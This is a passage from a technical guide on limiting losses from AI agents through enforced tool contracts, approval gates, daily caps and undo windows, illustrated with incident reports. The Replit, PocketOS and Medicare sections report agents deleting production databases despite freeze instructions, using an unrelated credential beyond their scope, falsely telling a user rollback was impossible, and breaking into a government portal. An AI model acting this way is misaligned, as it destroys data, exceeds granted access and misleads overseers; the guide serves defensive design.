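  effects: [shop balance, customer card, stock count, customer email]
  can_be_undone: no
call_sha256: "..."
valid_while: { contract_version: 4, refund_emails: on, refunded_cents: 0 }
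refund_request: "..."            # also the idempotency key
expires: 10m
if_dismissed_or_expired: refuse
```

The gate writes the card from the contract and the shop's records. If someone changes the email setting or issues another refund on the order before the call runs, the approval lapses and the gate requests a new one.

The approval should cover one refund rather than one attempt, because the first reply may get lost and the agent may have to retry. The server therefore has to look up the idempotency key before it tests the `valid_while` conditions. If the first attempt succeeded, the refunded amount is no longer zero, so a server that tested the conditions first would reject a legitimate retry. The agent would then have no confirmation that the customer had been paid.

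## Calculating the damage that remains possible

Even if the approval process works as intended, the shop's agent can issue small refunds without approval, and these add up. The shop can use the limits in the contract to calculate how much it could lose this way. Only limits enforced by code outside the model belong in the calculation, so an instruction in the prompt doesn't count.

### From limits to a ceiling

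The sample contract by Nakrani lets the agent refund up to 50 dollars without approval, with at most three refunds per run (one task from start to finish), five per customer per day and 20 per agent per minute. In the worst case, every refund is wrong and for the full 50 dollars:

```text
one run:                  3 × $50 = $150
one customer, one day:    5 × $50 = $250
one agent, one minute:   20 × $50 = $1,000
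```

A loss of 150 dollars per run sounds tolerable, but the contract doesn't limit the number of runs. If every incoming email starts a run, anyone who can send email can start as many as they like. With enough runs and customers, only the per-minute limit is left:

```text
20 × 60 × 24   = 28,800 refunds a day
28,800 × $50   = $1,440,000 a day
```

To reach that figure, an attacker would need 9,600 runs and at least 5,760 customers with money left to refund. Most shops are smaller than that. With R runs, C such customers and A agents in a day, the ceiling is

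```text
$50 × min(3R, 5C, 28,800A)
```

or the total that customers have paid and not yet received back, if that is lower. A shop with 400 such customers could lose at most 100,000 dollars a day. But R, C and A don't appear in the contract, so the ceiling rises as the shop grows, without anyone editing the contract.

The contract is missing a field for a daily cap on the total refunded without approval, across every run and agent. If the shop sets the cap at 2,000 dollars, the ceiling falls from 1.44 million dollars a day to 2,000. The shop could set the cap somewhat above the refund total for its busiest ordinary day.

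*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) describes a budget as a mechanical point at which an agent must stop, escalate or roll back. Escalating is best here because, if the gate refused all refunds once the cap was reached, an attacker could use up the cap each morning and keep honest customers from getting their money.

The gate also has to reserve the amount of each refund before the call and release it only after confirming that the refund failed. *Token Budgets* (2026), a catalogue of 63 cases in which agents overspent, includes a test of a proxy that receives a call's cost only after the call returns, so it can reject only the next call. If an agent has already refunded 1,950 dollars and then sends 20 calls at once, a gate that counts afterwards might allow all 20, for a total of 2,950 dollars.

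The cap should also cover any 24-hour period rather than a calendar day. If the count restarts at midnight, the agent can refund 2,000 dollars just before midnight and another 2,000 just after.

### Removing one limit at a time

To see which limits reduce the possible loss, the shop can remove each one and recalculate. The table assumes one agent, plenty of runs and customers, and payments large enough to refund. Without the 50-dollar threshold, the sample's upper limit of 5,000 dollars per refund applies.

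| Limit removed | One run | One customer, one day | One minute | Whole shop, one day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $150 | $250 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 50 dollars without approval | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 3 refunds per run | $250 | $250 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 5 per customer per day | $150 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 20 per minute | $150 | $250 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 2,000 dollars per day | $150 | $250 | $1,000 | $1,440,000 |

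Only the daily cap affects the last column. The limit per run has little effect because the sample ties each run to one customer, so the limit of five refunds per customer would still apply without it. The 50-dollar threshold matters more, since without it a single bad call could use up the whole day's cap. If the shop had neither the threshold nor the cap, the contract would allow 144 million dollars a day.

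The per-minute limit is less useful than it looks, because an agent issuing 20 refunds a minute reaches the daily cap in about two minutes, before anyone at the shop is likely to react.

### The undo window and the time to notice

The cap limits the loss per day, so the total depends on how long the fault lasts. Suppose a fault begins at 6 p.m. on a Friday and the staff notice it at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later. Under the cap, the agent could pay out 2,000 dollars at once, and again after 24 and 48 hours. The sample contract gives the shop 24 hours to void a refund.

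| | Paid out by Monday | Still reversible | Permanently lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the daily cap | $6,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| Without it | $3,780,000 | $1,440,000 | $2,340,000 |

The shop can reverse everything only if it notices the fault and voids the refunds within 24 hours of the first one. The simplest improvement is to alert somebody when the agent reaches the cap. If that person is on duty on Friday evening and stops the agent, the loss is 2,000 dollars, all of it still reversible.

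An agent that refunds cards through Stripe usually has no such window, so the whole 6,000 dollars would be lost unless the customers agreed to pay it back.

### Replit, July 2025

Counting calls works for refunds because each refund has a maximum amount. Deletion tools often have no such maximum, so one call can cause the entire loss.

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, whose users create software by describing it. After nine days, according to SaaStr, the agent deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and almost 1,200 company profiles. Fortune (2025) reports similar figures.

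Three statements about the system turned out to be absent, unenforced or false:

- **Scope was absent.** The test and live versions of the app shared one database, and SaaStr's team didn't know this. The agent's access for development therefore included live customer data.
- **The freeze was unenforced.** Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything, including eleven warnings in capital letters. SaaStr's account describes a true freeze as impossible to enforce on Replit's platform at the time.
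- **The agent's claim about recovery was false.** It told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data manually. The Stack quotes Replit documentation describing a rollback that included database changes.

The agent also wrote that it had panicked. This is weak evidence of the cause, since a model can produce plausible but false explanations of its actions.

An enforced contract would very probably have prevented the deletion. A limit of three calls per run would not have helped, but a credential without write access to the live database would have reduced the possible loss of live records to zero. If the host had displayed a rollback field, rather than leaving the agent to describe it, Lemkin would also have known how to recover.

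Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced soon afterwards that the company would separate development and production databases automatically. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent reads production data through a read-only copy.

If an agent does need to delete live records, the tool can limit how many it deletes per call. With limits of 20 records per call and three calls per run, a run can delete at most 60 records. A daily cap can limit the total, as it does for refunds.

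### PocketOS, April 2026

The founder of PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental companies, described how an agent deleted the company's production database (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*). The agent, running in the code editor Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. That volume held the production data and its backups.

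Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. He writes that Railway offered no way to restrict a token. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab contradicts him by listing narrower tokens for a workspace, a project or an environment, but concedes that the setup process didn't make the right choice obvious.

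The narrower tokens might not have helped anyway. Crane needed to limit what a token could do, and these tokens are limited only in where they work. If the domains belonged to the production environment, a token for managing them would still have worked on production.

Railway declared the effects of deletion accurately, at least in its API documentation. Eleven days earlier, another customer had deleted the wrong volume through the API and asked for help (antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgres volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the API deleted volumes immediately and permanently, as documented, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions in the web dashboard. A single contract for "delete a volume" would therefore have been wrong for one of the two routes. The API also ran the deletion without asking for confirmation.

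Cursor told the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but this instruction was only text in the prompt. A contract for the agent's listed tools might not have helped either, because the agent sent the request from the command line. Any gate would also have had to cover the terminal. The more dependable remedies were a token limited to domain changes and a delay in the API.

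Railway recovered the data and then gave API deletions the same 48-hour window. That would have been enough here, since Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. But the delay confused one customer, who saw volumes still listed after deleting them, assumed the calls had failed and kept repeating them (meirelon, *Detached volumes can't be deleted*). An agent could easily do the same, so a contract with an undo window should also define a status such as "queued for deletion".

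The data was recovered in both of these cases, but that doesn't always happen. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of months of work. Public cases are also a poor sample. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, cautions in its collection *Documented AI Agent Incidents* that public reports often contain little detail and that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

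### The Medicare portal, June 2026

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. It failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent broke into the portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its models accessed government websites without authorization.

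The agent read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, or deleted anything.

In this case, nothing enforced the boundary between public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and whatever limits it did have did not stop it from crossing that boundary.

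A contract would have helped only if it had been unusually specific. A list of permitted websites could reasonably have included the portal, which publishes statistics on medical spending. The agent also got in through the portal's public reporting interface, so a gate that checked only the address would have let the request through. A gate that accepted only the portal's documented report options would have been more likely to block the request, but a company can't write such rules for every site a research agent might visit.

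OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of agent runs. It emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 83 days after the incident. An undo window of 24 or 48 hours would have closed long before then, and it wouldn't have helped anyway, because reading a file can't be undone.

### Losses outside the ceiling

The 2,000-dollar ceiling covers only refunds made without approval in one day. Larger refunds that a worker approves by mistake need their own cap. If the agent has other tools that move money, the shop has to add their ceilings to this one or make all the tools share one cap.

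Harmful calls can also stay within the limits. If nobody noticed, an agent could lose 2,000 dollars every day, or 730,000 dollars a year. A patient attacker would take less, for example by using twenty accounts that each get one undeserved 50-dollar refund a week. This would cost the shop 52,000 dollars a year without exceeding any limit in the contract. The shop has to find this kind of fraud by looking for patterns in the audit log. The calculation also ignores harm from calls the agent fails to make, so it would show a loss of zero for an agent that wrongly turned down every refund request.

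Disclosed information has no equivalent of the 50-dollar maximum. A single email can contain the whole customer list, so a limit on the number of emails does little to bound the damage. A size limit is only slightly better, because a password or private key fits in a few lines. The shop can estimate the damage better by listing everything the agent can read in a session where it can also send data out, and assuming all of it could leak.

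Other losses fall on people who have no connection to the agent. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday, and the next morning people arrived to collect rental cars from companies that had no record of who they were. Crane spent Saturday helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. He had restored a three-month-old backup, so newer customers were still paying for the service although their accounts were missing from the database, and he expected the billing corrections to take weeks. Railway later recovered the data, but that didn't undo Saturday's disruption.

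Information Age reports that the Medicare incident also led to a government taskforce and a rapid review, and strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027. A company could not have worked out any of these consequences from the limits on its agent's tools.
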